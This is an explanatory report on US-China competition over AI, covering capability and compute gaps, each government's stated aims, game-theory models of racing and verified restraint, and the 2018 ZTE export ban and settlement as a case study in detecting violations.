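# Easing US-China rivalry over AI: international coordination and the trade and technology deals that affect it

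## What the United States and China are competing for

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat it as a source of national power. American officials openly describe a race. Chinese officials talk more about development and shared benefits, though their long-range plan also aims for China to lead the world in AI. Each government worries about what the other would do in war, espionage or trade if it had a large lead. Since 2018 the two have nevertheless made deals that affect AI, most of them about tariffs, chips or minerals and a few about AI itself.

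The United States and China are competing for what is usually called AI dominance, a lead in AI large enough to give one state a lasting military or economic advantage over its rivals. People use the phrase for at least three different leads. A country may have the best models, which are the trained programs that answer questions, write software or steer machines. It may have the most compute, the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that companies need to train and run those models. Or its economy and armed forces may use AI more widely than any other country's. At the end of 2026 the United States is ahead on models and compute, but which country is ahead on use depends on what is counted.

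### Where each country stands

American companies make the best models. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had examined until then, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier.

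The gap looks much smaller when expressed as a percentage. Analysts at the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*). By October the firm's figure was about 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily. Both figures predate the American releases of November.

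A gap of 3% and a gap of eight months can both be right, because strong models now score near the top of many older tests, where the differences between them are small. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, CAISI measured 90% for DeepSeek V4 and 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private test of rewriting programs in another computer language, they scored 44% and 78%. CAISI combined its nine tests using a method from school examinations, which gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and calculates the chance of success from the difference. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means the American model had more than ten times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek's own report, which used tests the company had selected, implied a lag of only two months.

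CAISI is part of the US government, so its result calls for some caution. But it fixed its list of tests in advance, and its result is close to Epoch AI's average. It is also fairly close to estimates from researchers at DeepSeek, who put their lag at three to six months, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). They thought the lag could reach nine months if they lost all access to distillation, the practice of training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. All these comparisons cover only released models, not any that companies in either country are holding back.

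A lead of a few months amounts to AI dominance only if the leader can turn it into a lasting advantage, for instance by using its models to speed up the research behind the next ones. Otherwise, the follower has the same capability by the following year.

There is less doubt that the United States leads in compute, though public totals are scarce. In *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), the White House claimed that the country leads in data centre construction and in the performance of computing hardware. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes Chinese companies as working with less compute and making up for it through efficiency. The best evidence of the American lead is how much Chinese companies depend on renting American chips in other countries. Moonshot AI, one of the leading Chinese developers, expects the interval between its major releases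 to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses that access, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). China has a great deal of computing capacity at home, but Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese state research academy, told China Daily that domestic chips often run on different software systems, so developers lose time adapting their models to each. China's clearest advantage is electricity. The White House conceded in its plan that American generating capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China rapidly built out its grid.

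Use is the hardest of the three to measure. The United States leads in private investment, with $285.9 billion, and China leads in robots, according to Caixin Global's (2026) summary of Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. Chinese models are also cheap. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 less expensive than the nearest comparable American model on five of seven tests. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can choose among many companies' models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most popular model in the 30 days to 7 October 2026, and two models from the phone maker Xiaomi were in the top ten. However, OpenRouter's users tend to care about price, and its count excludes people who use an AI company's own service directly.

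Outsiders have very little data for measuring how far armed forces have adopted AI. In its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), reproduced in full in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, the White House instructs the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to keep comparing AI adoption by the American, competing and hostile security establishments. The department and the agencies have an obvious reason to keep any findings secret.

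### What each government says it wants

The American aim is to win. In a statement at the front of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Donald Trump called it a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan's opening lines, as Asia Times reported them, give the reason: the country whose AI industry grows biggest will write the world's standards for the technology and gain from it both economically and militarily. (Since 2026 the administration has called AI "super intelligence", or SI. Chinese texts keep "AI".)

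The White House wants the United States to have the most powerful AI systems in the world and the most inventive uses of them. It sees slow adoption by large organisations as the bottleneck, rather than a shortage of models. It wants the armed forces to adopt AI "aggressively" and to have priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency. It proposes to sell allies a full package of American chips, models and software so that they do not come to depend on China. The plan describes advanced compute as a source of "novel military capabilities" and calls for denying it to rivals through tighter export controls, which are rules that forbid sending listed goods or technology abroad or require a government licence for it. The White House is prepared to impose tariffs on allies that sell China what American companies may not. It also wants to counter Chinese influence in the United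 Nations and other international bodies. The plan does not propose any agreement with China.

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, had set out its aims eight years earlier, in a long-range plan issued in July 2017. DigiChina's *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017) is an English translation. The State Council wanted Chinese AI to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020 and some of it to lead the world by 2025. By 2030, China was to be "the world's primary AI innovation center", with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The plan discusses national defence throughout, calling for military and civilian researchers to share their results and for AI to strengthen the armed forces. The State Council also acknowledged weaknesses, including in high-end chips. Nine years later, in the same October article in China Daily, Tang Jie,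 a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, still listed high-end chips among the things China lacks.

The later policy, known in English as "AI Plus", is mostly about using AI. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025) sets targets for smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The policy covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council also promises support for Chinese AI chips and for open-source models, which anyone may download and adapt. It calls AI an international public good and wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing it, which is close to the reverse of the American plan on diplomacy.

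Not all of these aims conflict. China can reach 90% adoption without harming the United States, and American hospitals can use more AI without harming China. But only one country can be first in AI, and both governments have stated that goal in writing. There is more scope for agreement on aims that both countries can achieve.

### The chip supply chain

No country makes the most advanced AI chips alone. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes them, largely in Taiwan, and prints the finest circuits with machines that only ASML of the Netherlands sells. China refines most of the world's rare earths, a family of metals used in magnets and precision equipment, and produces nearly all the gallium, which some kinds of chip require. The United States and its allies control the design and the machinery, with "near-monopolies" according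 to the White House plan, while China controls several of the minerals. The United States can slow Chinese AI by refusing export licences for chips, and China can slow American and allied factories by refusing them for metals. Talks that begin with tariffs on ordinary goods therefore often end up including AI hardware. Diplomats call this issue linkage, which means making a concession on one subject depend on a concession on another.

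Each government is also trying to depend less on the other. The White House wants American chip factories and export controls that cover the components of chipmaking machines as well as the machines themselves. China's State Council wants breakthroughs in Chinese chips. If either succeeds, the other will have less to bargain with, so the leverage that makes trade deals possible may not last.

### The security dilemma

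Suppose the American government uses an AI model to find flaws in the software of its own power grid so that engineers can repair them. The same model can find flaws in Chinese software, and Chinese officials cannot see which use the Americans are making of it. If they assume the worst, they will want a model at least as good. American officials then face the same uncertainty about the Chinese model and have a reason to train a stronger one, even though neither government wants a fight. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, so the other responds in kind.

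Similar reasoning appears in both countries' plans. The State Council justified its 2017 plan partly by noting that developed countries were already making AI a national strategy, and Trump justified his by citing "global competitors" racing to exploit it.

Fear explains only part of the rivalry. A state that wants only safety will relax once it has good evidence that its rival is not preparing an attack, but a state that wants to be first will keep going. Both "unchallenged" dominance and the "commanding heights" of AI technology that China's State Council hopes to occupy by 2030 are more than anyone needs for safety. How much an agreement can do depends on the mixture of motives, which game theorists have tried to capture in models of racing. Some analysts doubt that the two countries are running the same race.

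### Ways of managing the rivalry

Coordination means states adjusting their actions in light of what others agree to do, through a treaty, an informal understanding or a shared institution. Several possible instruments came up in one week of September 2026, when President Xi Jinping visited Washington. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Xi, standing beside Trump, said that AI must always remain under human control. At the UN Security Council, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked for small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then for verification, meaning ways to check that governments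 were keeping them.

| Instrument | What it does | How the other side can tell whether it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade truce | Suspends tariffs or export restrictions for a time while talks go on | Companies notice at once if the tariffs or licence refusals return | The US-China tariff truce of December 2018 |
| Export control | Keeps goods or technology from a rival | One state imposes it alone, then has to look for smuggling and other ways round it | The US licence rule of 19 November 2026 for Chinese companies' use of large overseas data centres |
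| Confidence-building measure | Lowers the risk of misreading a rival without limiting its forces | Each side finds out in a crisis whether the other picks up the phone | Bessent's proposed incident notices |
| Declared norm | Puts on record how a government says states should behave | Hardly at all, until someone openly breaks it | Xi's statement on human control |
| Verified limit | Caps or bans an activity and lets others check | Through inspections, or technical monitoring of chips and data centres | None yet between the two countries on AI; Amodei's proposal points towards one |
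| Shared institution | Gives states a standing place to talk, set standards or pool knowledge | Membership is public, but influence is harder to see | The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026 with 29 countries |

Trade truces and export controls act on compute, because chips and minerals cross borders and officials can count them. Confidence-building measures and declared norms mostly concern how AI is used, above all by armed forces and in emergencies. Very few measures act on the models themselves, because a company can train a model inside one country and copy it in minutes, and a foreign government may first learn of it when the company announces it. A verified limit could in principle cover models, but each government would have to open some of its most secret facilities to its main rival, which largely explains why governments start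 with less demanding measures.

These categories overlap in practice. A government can promise to relax export controls in return for an agreement on something else, and looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests that week. Other governments can also see safety limits as disguised export controls. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new organisation, warned the Security Council that measures in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

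## When racing is rational and when agreement can hold

Whether two governments can agree to slow down depends largely on what each would gain by racing while the other held back. Game theorists study such choices using payoffs, numbers that show how much a player values each outcome. In the two games below, the United States and China each choose between racing (developing AI as fast as they can) and restraint (accepting some limit on its development). The games differ only in the payoff for racing while the other shows restraint.

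| Outcome for a country | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 2 |
| Both restrain themselves | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It restrains itself alone | 0 | 0 |

### Temptation and fear

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the other country does. If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back too. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. China's payoffs are the same, so both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer 3. Promising to hold back does not help, because each would gain by breaking the promise.

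The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together if none of them runs off after a rabbit. Here racing alone brings 2, less than the 3 from joint restraint, so a country that expects the other to hold back has no wish to cheat. It may still race because it fears that the other will. Suppose American officials think China will hold back with probability p. Restraint then brings them 3p on average, and racing brings 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is at least as good as racing if p is at least 1/2. If they put the chance at 40%, they race, even though both governments would prefer the agreement.

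*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma to analyse the security dilemma. Good evidence that the other side intends to cooperate can be enough to secure cooperation in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, each side gains by cheating even if it is certain the other will hold back.

It is hard to tell from speeches which game a government thinks it is in. Jervis advised a state that wants cooperation to play down what it could gain by exploiting the other side and stress what it would gain from working together. But a state that planned to cheat would talk the same way. Steps that require a sacrifice, such as opening a facility or giving up an export, are better evidence.

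### Conditions for cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, listed five conditions that make cooperation more likely. They were writing about companies that might neglect safety to get ahead, but the arithmetic is the same for states. One condition is high trust, meaning a high probability p. The other four concern the payoffs, and each of the changes below would by itself lower the trust required in the stag hunt from 1/2 to 1/3.

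| Condition | Meaning | Change in payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Mutual restraint is worth more | From 3 to 4 |
| Low exposure | Holding back alone costs less | From 0 to 0.5 |
| Low advantage | Racing alone brings less | From 2 to 1 |
| Shared downside | A mutual race is worse | From 1 to 0.5 |

With these numbers, reducing exposure by half a point helps as much as raising the payoff from mutual restraint by one point. In the prisoner's dilemma, the most useful change is to reduce the advantage of racing alone. Once that advantage falls below 3, the game becomes a stag hunt.

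Jervis had drawn up almost the same list four decades earlier, and he thought exposure to a broken agreement mattered most. A state that can survive one does not have to guess what its rival will do, because it can wait to see and then respond. His example was the American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents believed the United States had enough of a margin to stay safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a while, but supporters expected even a temporary Soviet lead to be disastrous. Americans are having a similar argument about how much a few months' lead in AI matters. Jervis also warned that when a state feels safe because it is stronger than everyone else, its rivals have a reason to arm.

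He also asked when one state's safety comes at another's expense. It need not if defending is easier than attacking, or if defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. AI models that search for software flaws don't meet the second condition. Whether AI meets the first depends on whether attackers or defenders are faster, which may vary by the kind of system.

Making a mutual race look worse can backfire. If both countries come to think a mutual race is worse than holding back alone (say, a payoff of −1 instead of the 1 in the prisoner's dilemma), they are playing Chicken, the game in which two drivers head straight for each other. Each then has a reason to convince the other that it will never give way, and a government that visibly fears a race is easier to blackmail with the threat of one.

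### How quickly someone must catch a cheat

An agreement can hold in a prisoner's dilemma if the game is repeated. Suppose the two countries play in rounds with no fixed end, and each holds back until the other races, then races in every later round. Let d be the discount factor, the value today of one point in the next round. Keeping the agreement is worth 3 + 3d + 3d² + …, which equals 3/(1 − d). Cheating yields 4 at once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 4 + d/(1 − d). Multiplying both totals by 1 − d shows that keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if 3 ≥ 4 − 3d, so d must be at least 1/3.

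That calculation assumes the other country discovers the cheating after one round. If discovery takes k rounds, the cheat gets 4 in each of them and 1 in every later round, so the condition becomes d^k ≥ 1/3. A government with a discount factor of 0.9 will keep the agreement if discovery takes no more than 10 rounds, because 0.9^10 is about 0.35 and 0.9^11 is about 0.31. With a discount factor of 0.6, the limit is two rounds.

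Speed therefore matters more than thoroughness in inspections. The delay runs from the first violation until the other country responds, so it includes the weeks officials spend arguing over the evidence and the time needed to restart a programme. Both governments must prefer to comply, so the deadline depends on the less patient one. A larger payoff from racing alone also shortens the deadline. If that payoff were 7 instead of 4, a government with a discount factor of 0.9 would have to expect discovery within three rounds.

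Agreements are especially hard to sustain with short-lived governments. A leader who has a 60% chance of still being in office next round, and who cares only about results while in office, has a discount factor of at most 0.6. If a round lasts six months, inspectors have one year to catch this leader cheating, compared with five years for a patient government. Jervis noted that no leader can bind their successors. He suggested breaking a large bargain into a series of small ones, so that each violation gains little and is detected before the next exchange.

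Economists have found similar deadlines in more detailed models. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied two companies that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady speed g, with 1 as the companies' top speed. When the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. The question is whether both will keep to the speed of safety research, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. If a company's own progress raises its profits at rate α and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β, the answer depends on how the risk compares with two cutoffs:

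- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the growth that both give up by pacing together, pacing cannot last.
- Between that and (1 − g)α, the growth that one company gives up by slowing down alone, pacing lasts only if each learns of the other's progress soon enough. The threat of an endless race keeps them to it, as in the small game.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing can last however slowly the news travels.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, officials who think the dangers of AI are small will have little interest in a pause, however good the inspectors are.

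The time available to detect cheating can also shrink during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower, six months apart, that agree to pause AI development for three years but keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. A follower that secretly resumed work at the start would need 12 months to catch the leader. After one year of the pause it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, although the visible gap between the two would not have changed. With Gan's payoffs, which are ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma, a 32% chance of discovery in time is enough to deter cheating. But maintaining that chance takes more inspection as the time shrinks, and after about 19 months the cost exceeds what either country gains from the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to almost 32 months, and doubling it rules out a pause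 from the start.

Gan also found that an agreement is harder to sustain between near equals than between a leader and a distant follower. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. So the export controls that China most resents may also give the United States time to detect a violation. Gan's dates are illustrative, because there is no evidence of how much either government values survival or control. They also depend on the assumption that overtaking a paused rival is valuable in itself. In Gan's main example, a follower that cheated throughout the pause and moved ahead would still lose the race to the most advanced AI after the leader restarted.

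An agreement can be unsafe even with faster monitoring. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on chips with built-in controls, treats the best agreement as the one that least increases the first defector's chance of winning. If inspectors could see violations almost as they happened, a country that cheated would have to finish its decisive move within hours. Governments that believed this was possible could not rely on inspection alone.

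### Racing at the expense of safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each competitor choose how much safety to sacrifice for speed, whereas in the small games a country chooses only whether to race. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

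A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the level of enmity. When e is 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high µ means that skill matters more than risk-taking.

If no team knows even its own capability, a small cut in safety, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where s is the level of safety and e is the enmity between teams. The cut also adds a risk of ε/n, because each of the n teams would have won one time in n anyway. Teams therefore settle at s = µ/(en), where the two effects balance, or at full safety if that value exceeds 1. More rivals or more enmity means less safety.

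Armstrong and colleagues worked out the chance of disaster for three levels of knowledge. Their formulas give these results:

| Case | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

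Knowing a rival's position can raise the danger because the leader then knows exactly how much safety it has to give up. Suppose the leader is ahead by a gap Δ and chooses safety s. To beat it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to s − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the second team, where e is the level of enmity. The second team stops competing when the two payoffs are equal, at s = Δ/e. With full enmity (e = 1) and a gap of 0.1, the leader's safety level is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if it is weak, and weak teams seldom win.

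The last row of the table is an exception. When enmity is low and skill matters little, open knowledge is safer than private knowledge, though complete ignorance is safer still. The United States and China can hardly remain completely ignorant, because US government testers publish estimates of how far Chinese models lag. In this model, such a report is dangerous if it shows a close race and reassuring if it shows a wide gap.

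In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found both effects in a model of states adopting a dangerous military technology. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they concluded that public information is usually less risky than private information. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. The 2013 model is as decisive as a race can be, because the highest score always wins, which may explain some of the disagreement.

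Another reason not to read the 2013 result as a case against inspection is that the teams in that model have no agreement to keep, so they can use what they learn only to compete. Two countries that have promised restraint each need information to know whether the other is keeping its promise. But an inspector who checks a data centre may also learn how advanced its owner is.

Even information about compliance can do harm. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines companies that would each stop if the other did but cannot be sure that the other is rational. If they trust each other little, both race until disaster, while with moderate trust they may either stop at once or race to the end. In the moderate case, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each company loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped before it stops itself. Stopping first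 becomes safe again only when detection is faster still.

The country that is behind may be the more dangerous one. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard that is weak or faces only a moderately hostile rival usually waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology. A capable laggard facing a bitter enemy is more likely to take the risk while still behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human volunteers who were losing similarly chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to what their opponent had just done. This result fits the model, though it comes from volunteers rather than governments.

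A leader can stop a laggard from gambling by offering it something in exchange. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the international nuclear agency, models a deal in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology. The deal holds without an outside enforcer. When being first is very valuable, however, it works only if the gap between the two is neither too wide nor too narrow.

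### Objections to the models

#### Countries are not single players

All these models assume that a country or company acts as a single decision-maker. But the American government does not run the laboratories it would have to restrain, and American companies race each other as well as China. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more companies shifts its resources towards speed. A president could therefore sincerely promise to slow AI development and fail to do so.

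A defender of the models can reply that governments do act as single players where they control the means of carrying out an agreement. Washington issues export licences and Beijing issues licences for minerals, so each can keep a promise about them. This is a good reason to expect agreements on goods before agreements on research.

Askell and colleagues pointed out that a company may break an agreement unintentionally, or that the two sides may disagree about whether it has. If the rule is to retaliate permanently, one false alarm would end cooperation. But such a harsh rule is often unnecessary. In the repeated game above, if cheating is discovered after one round, a single round of racing in reply lowers the cheating government's payoff by 2d. This is enough to cancel the gain of 1 and deter any government whose discount factor d is at least 1/2. After that round, the two sides can return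 to restraint.

#### There may be no finishing line

Armstrong and colleagues treated the first powerful AI as the end of the race. Askell and colleagues thought companies might instead race perpetually to stay ahead, and doubted that being first is always an advantage, since latecomers can copy. *To regulate or not* (2019) falls between these views, modeling a race of many rounds in which careful developers use more resources and move more slowly. More rounds give players more chances to reward restraint and punish cheating.

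There is a serious argument that the race has a finishing line. If AI speeds up AI research enough, a small lead could grow until the follower can never catch up, and Askell and colleagues accepted that very rapid progress would make the race more like a game played once. The repeated game can include this possibility. Suppose each round carries a 30% chance that someone wins for good, so that later rounds no longer matter. A discount factor of 0.9 then falls to 0.63, and the deadline for catching a cheat falls from 10 rounds to two. The fear of a finishing line can therefore weaken an agreement even if neither side is sure there is one.

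#### Nobody knows the payoffs

Papers disagree about the payoffs from racing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma between governments that care about their capability relative to a rival's. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could instead lead countries to a moratorium. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing leaves safety researchers less time at every level of capability, which lowers the value of winning. If that loss is large enough, the game is a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, and each government would prefer to hold back if it expected the other to do the same.

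But more danger does not always make agreement easier. In Gan's main example, a mutual race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, and a country that catches its rival cheating would start racing again. When Gan raised the risk to about 80%, the leader preferred to keep waiting, so its threat to restart was not credible and no amount of monitoring could deter cheating at the start of the pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, companies find pacing easier when the risk is high. The results differ partly because danger in their model can make a company slow down even when its rival does not, while Gan's follower can still profit from cheating if the leader is too frightened to respond.

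Governments can tell a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt by ranking the outcomes, which is arguably easier than judging their exact values. A ranking is not enough to set a deadline for inspectors, however, and it can be wrong if officials leave out an outcome. Jervis quoted a British army memorandum of 1903 about rival railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It recommended building after comparing what would happen if Britain built a railway, if Russia did, and if both did, but it left out the possibility that neither would.

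## The ZTE ban and settlement of 2018

In April 2018 the US government barred American companies from supplying ZTE, China's second-largest maker of telecoms network equipment. Within four weeks ZTE halted its main operations. President Trump then intervened to save it, and in July the government lifted the ban after ZTE paid a $1 billion penalty and agreed to let American-chosen monitors into the company. The case began over sales to Iran and had nothing to do with AI, but it showed both governments how much a large Chinese technology company depended on American chips. ZTE had also broken an earlier settlement, so the dates in the case show how long it took to detect a violation, which is only an assumption in the models above.

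### How ZTE broke its first settlement

From 2010 to 2016 ZTE supplied Iran with telecoms networks built around American equipment, in violation of a US embargo. It also made 283 shipments of controlled goods to North Korea. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary of Commerce Wilbur L. Ross, Jr. Announces $1.19 Billion Penalty* (2017), investigators opened the case in 2012 after press reports. In late 2013 ZTE's managers planned to resume the Iranian shipments, while the company kept telling investigators it had stopped them. In early 2016 ZTE had a team of 13 employees destroying records, and the team members deleted their own emails every night.

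In March 2016 the Commerce Department put ZTE on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence that is often refused. This threat to its supplies finally made ZTE negotiate, according to the Benton Institute's *ZTE to Pay $892 Million to U.S.* A year after the listing, ZTE admitted 380 violations and agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion. The U.S. Department of Justice announced that ZTE also pleaded guilty to three crimes, including obstruction of justice, and accepted an independent monitor for three years.

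ZTE had to pay $892 million of the $1.19 billion. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, suspended the other $300 million for seven years. It also suspended a denial order, which would bar anyone from supplying ZTE with goods or technology covered by US export rules. The bureau could activate both if ZTE broke the terms, which included a requirement to tell the truth.

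ZTE broke that agreement within four months. In letters of November 2016 and July 2017, it told the US government that it had disciplined, or would discipline, 39 employees involved in the violations. In February 2018 the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for their job and pay records. ZTE had not sent the promised letters of reprimand, and had paid all but one of the employees concerned their bonuses. ZTE argued that it would have been irrational to lie over something so small when a denial order "would effectively destroy the Company". The bureau replied in its *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* (2018) that ZTE had been taking irrational risks for years, and that another $300 million in penalties was unlikely to reform the company when $892 million had failed to. The order took effect on 15 April and was to last until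 March 2025.

Nearly nine months passed between the July letter and the ban, mostly because the bureau took more than six months to ask for the records that exposed the lie, even though a monitor was already reviewing ZTE's compliance. Once it asked, the bureau got an admission in under five weeks and imposed the ban about six weeks after that.

The ban hurt ZTE very quickly. ZTE bought processors from Qualcomm and optical chips from Lumentum, Fortune (2018) reported, and American companies provided 25% to 30% of its supply chain, according to The China Project's *U.S. Senate clashes with Trump on China's ZTE*. Losing that share was enough to halt its main operations, since ZTE could not sell phones without processors. On 9 May, ZTE told investors that those operations had ceased, Meyer (2018) reported in *One of the World's Biggest Phone Firms Is Stopping Operations*.

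### The rescue and the second settlement

Four days later, Trump (2018) announced in *Tweets of May 13, 2018* that he and Xi were working to get ZTE back into business. "Too many jobs in China lost," he wrote, adding that he had told the Commerce Department to get it done. The tweet surprised many of his advisers, and government agencies had not discussed it beforehand, according to a Wall Street Journal report that WBUR (2018) quoted.

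ZTE signed a new settlement on 7 June. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Superseding Settlement Agreement* (2018) was much stricter than the first settlement, set out in the bureau's *Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation and ZTE Kangxun Telecommunications Ltd* (March 2017).

| Term | March 2017 | June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | $661 million, with $300 million of it suspended | $1.761 billion: $361 million already paid, $1 billion more to pay and $400 million in escrow |
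| Suspended denial order | Seven years | Ten years |
| Who watches ZTE | A monitor under the plea agreement for three years, then an auditor chosen from three candidates proposed by ZTE | A compliance coordinator selected by the bureau, for ten years |
| If the watcher finds unreported violations | Usually tells ZTE first, which has 14 business days to inform the bureau | Promptly tells both the bureau and ZTE |
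| US checks in China on how ZTE uses American goods | Under an understanding with China's Ministry of Commerce | Outside that understanding, for transactions after 2 March 2017 |
| Management | Four officials leave, under the plea agreement | Both boards leave, with everyone at or above senior vice president |

The compliance coordinator reports equally to ZTE's leadership and to the bureau, and has a staff of at least six at ZTE's expense. The coordinator has access to any personnel, records, systems and facilities that bear on compliance with US export rules. If ZTE objects to a coordinator's request, the bureau decides. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross told CNBC that this was "literally embedding a compliance department of our choosing into the company", according to National Review. ZTE also had to tell the bureau what share of the company the Chinese government owned or controlled, and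 to publish the export classification of every product covered by US rules.

ZTE could still withhold documents from the bureau as Chinese state secrets, although it had to count and describe them and confirm that it had asked Beijing to release them. The bureau was supposed to select the coordinator within 30 days, but the U.S. Department of Commerce (2018) announced its choice, the former federal prosecutor Roscoe Howard, only in August. By then ZTE had been buying American parts for weeks. The bureau had ended the ban on 13 July, once the company had paid the $1 billion and put the $400 million in escrow (*Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018*, 2018).

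Even so, the monitoring was unusually strong. Plainly with the earlier delay in mind, officials said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018) that the new access would greatly speed up the detection of violations. The case shows that foreign inspectors can get extensive access to a Chinese technology company, including one with Chinese state shareholders, if the company has no better choice. It is much weaker evidence that governments would accept the same. The United States chose the coordinator, made the final decision in every dispute and gave ZTE no right to inspect anything in return. ZTE agreed because it would otherwise have closed. Neither Washington nor Beijing can put the other under that kind of pressure, and an inspector of AI laboratories would have to look at research, whereas Howard's team only had to track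 what ZTE did with American goods.

### Law enforcement or bargaining chip?

The two governments were also negotiating over tariffs and the US trade deficit at the time, and Ross maintained throughout that the talks had no connection with ZTE. When the department imposed the ban in April, it described the ban as a regulatory action unrelated to trade (Meyer 2018). On 14 May Ross said that ZTE was "an enforcement action separate from trade", and a few hours later Trump appeared to contradict him, according to AJOT, a trade journal. Ross repeated his position to CNBC on the day of the settlement.

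Trump was much less careful, writing in *Tweets of May 16, 2018* that nothing had happened with ZTE "except as it pertains to the larger trade deal". In June his trade adviser Peter Navarro said on Fox News that the rescue was "a personal favor to the president of China", according to FreightWaves' *White House sending mixed messages on ZTE deal*.

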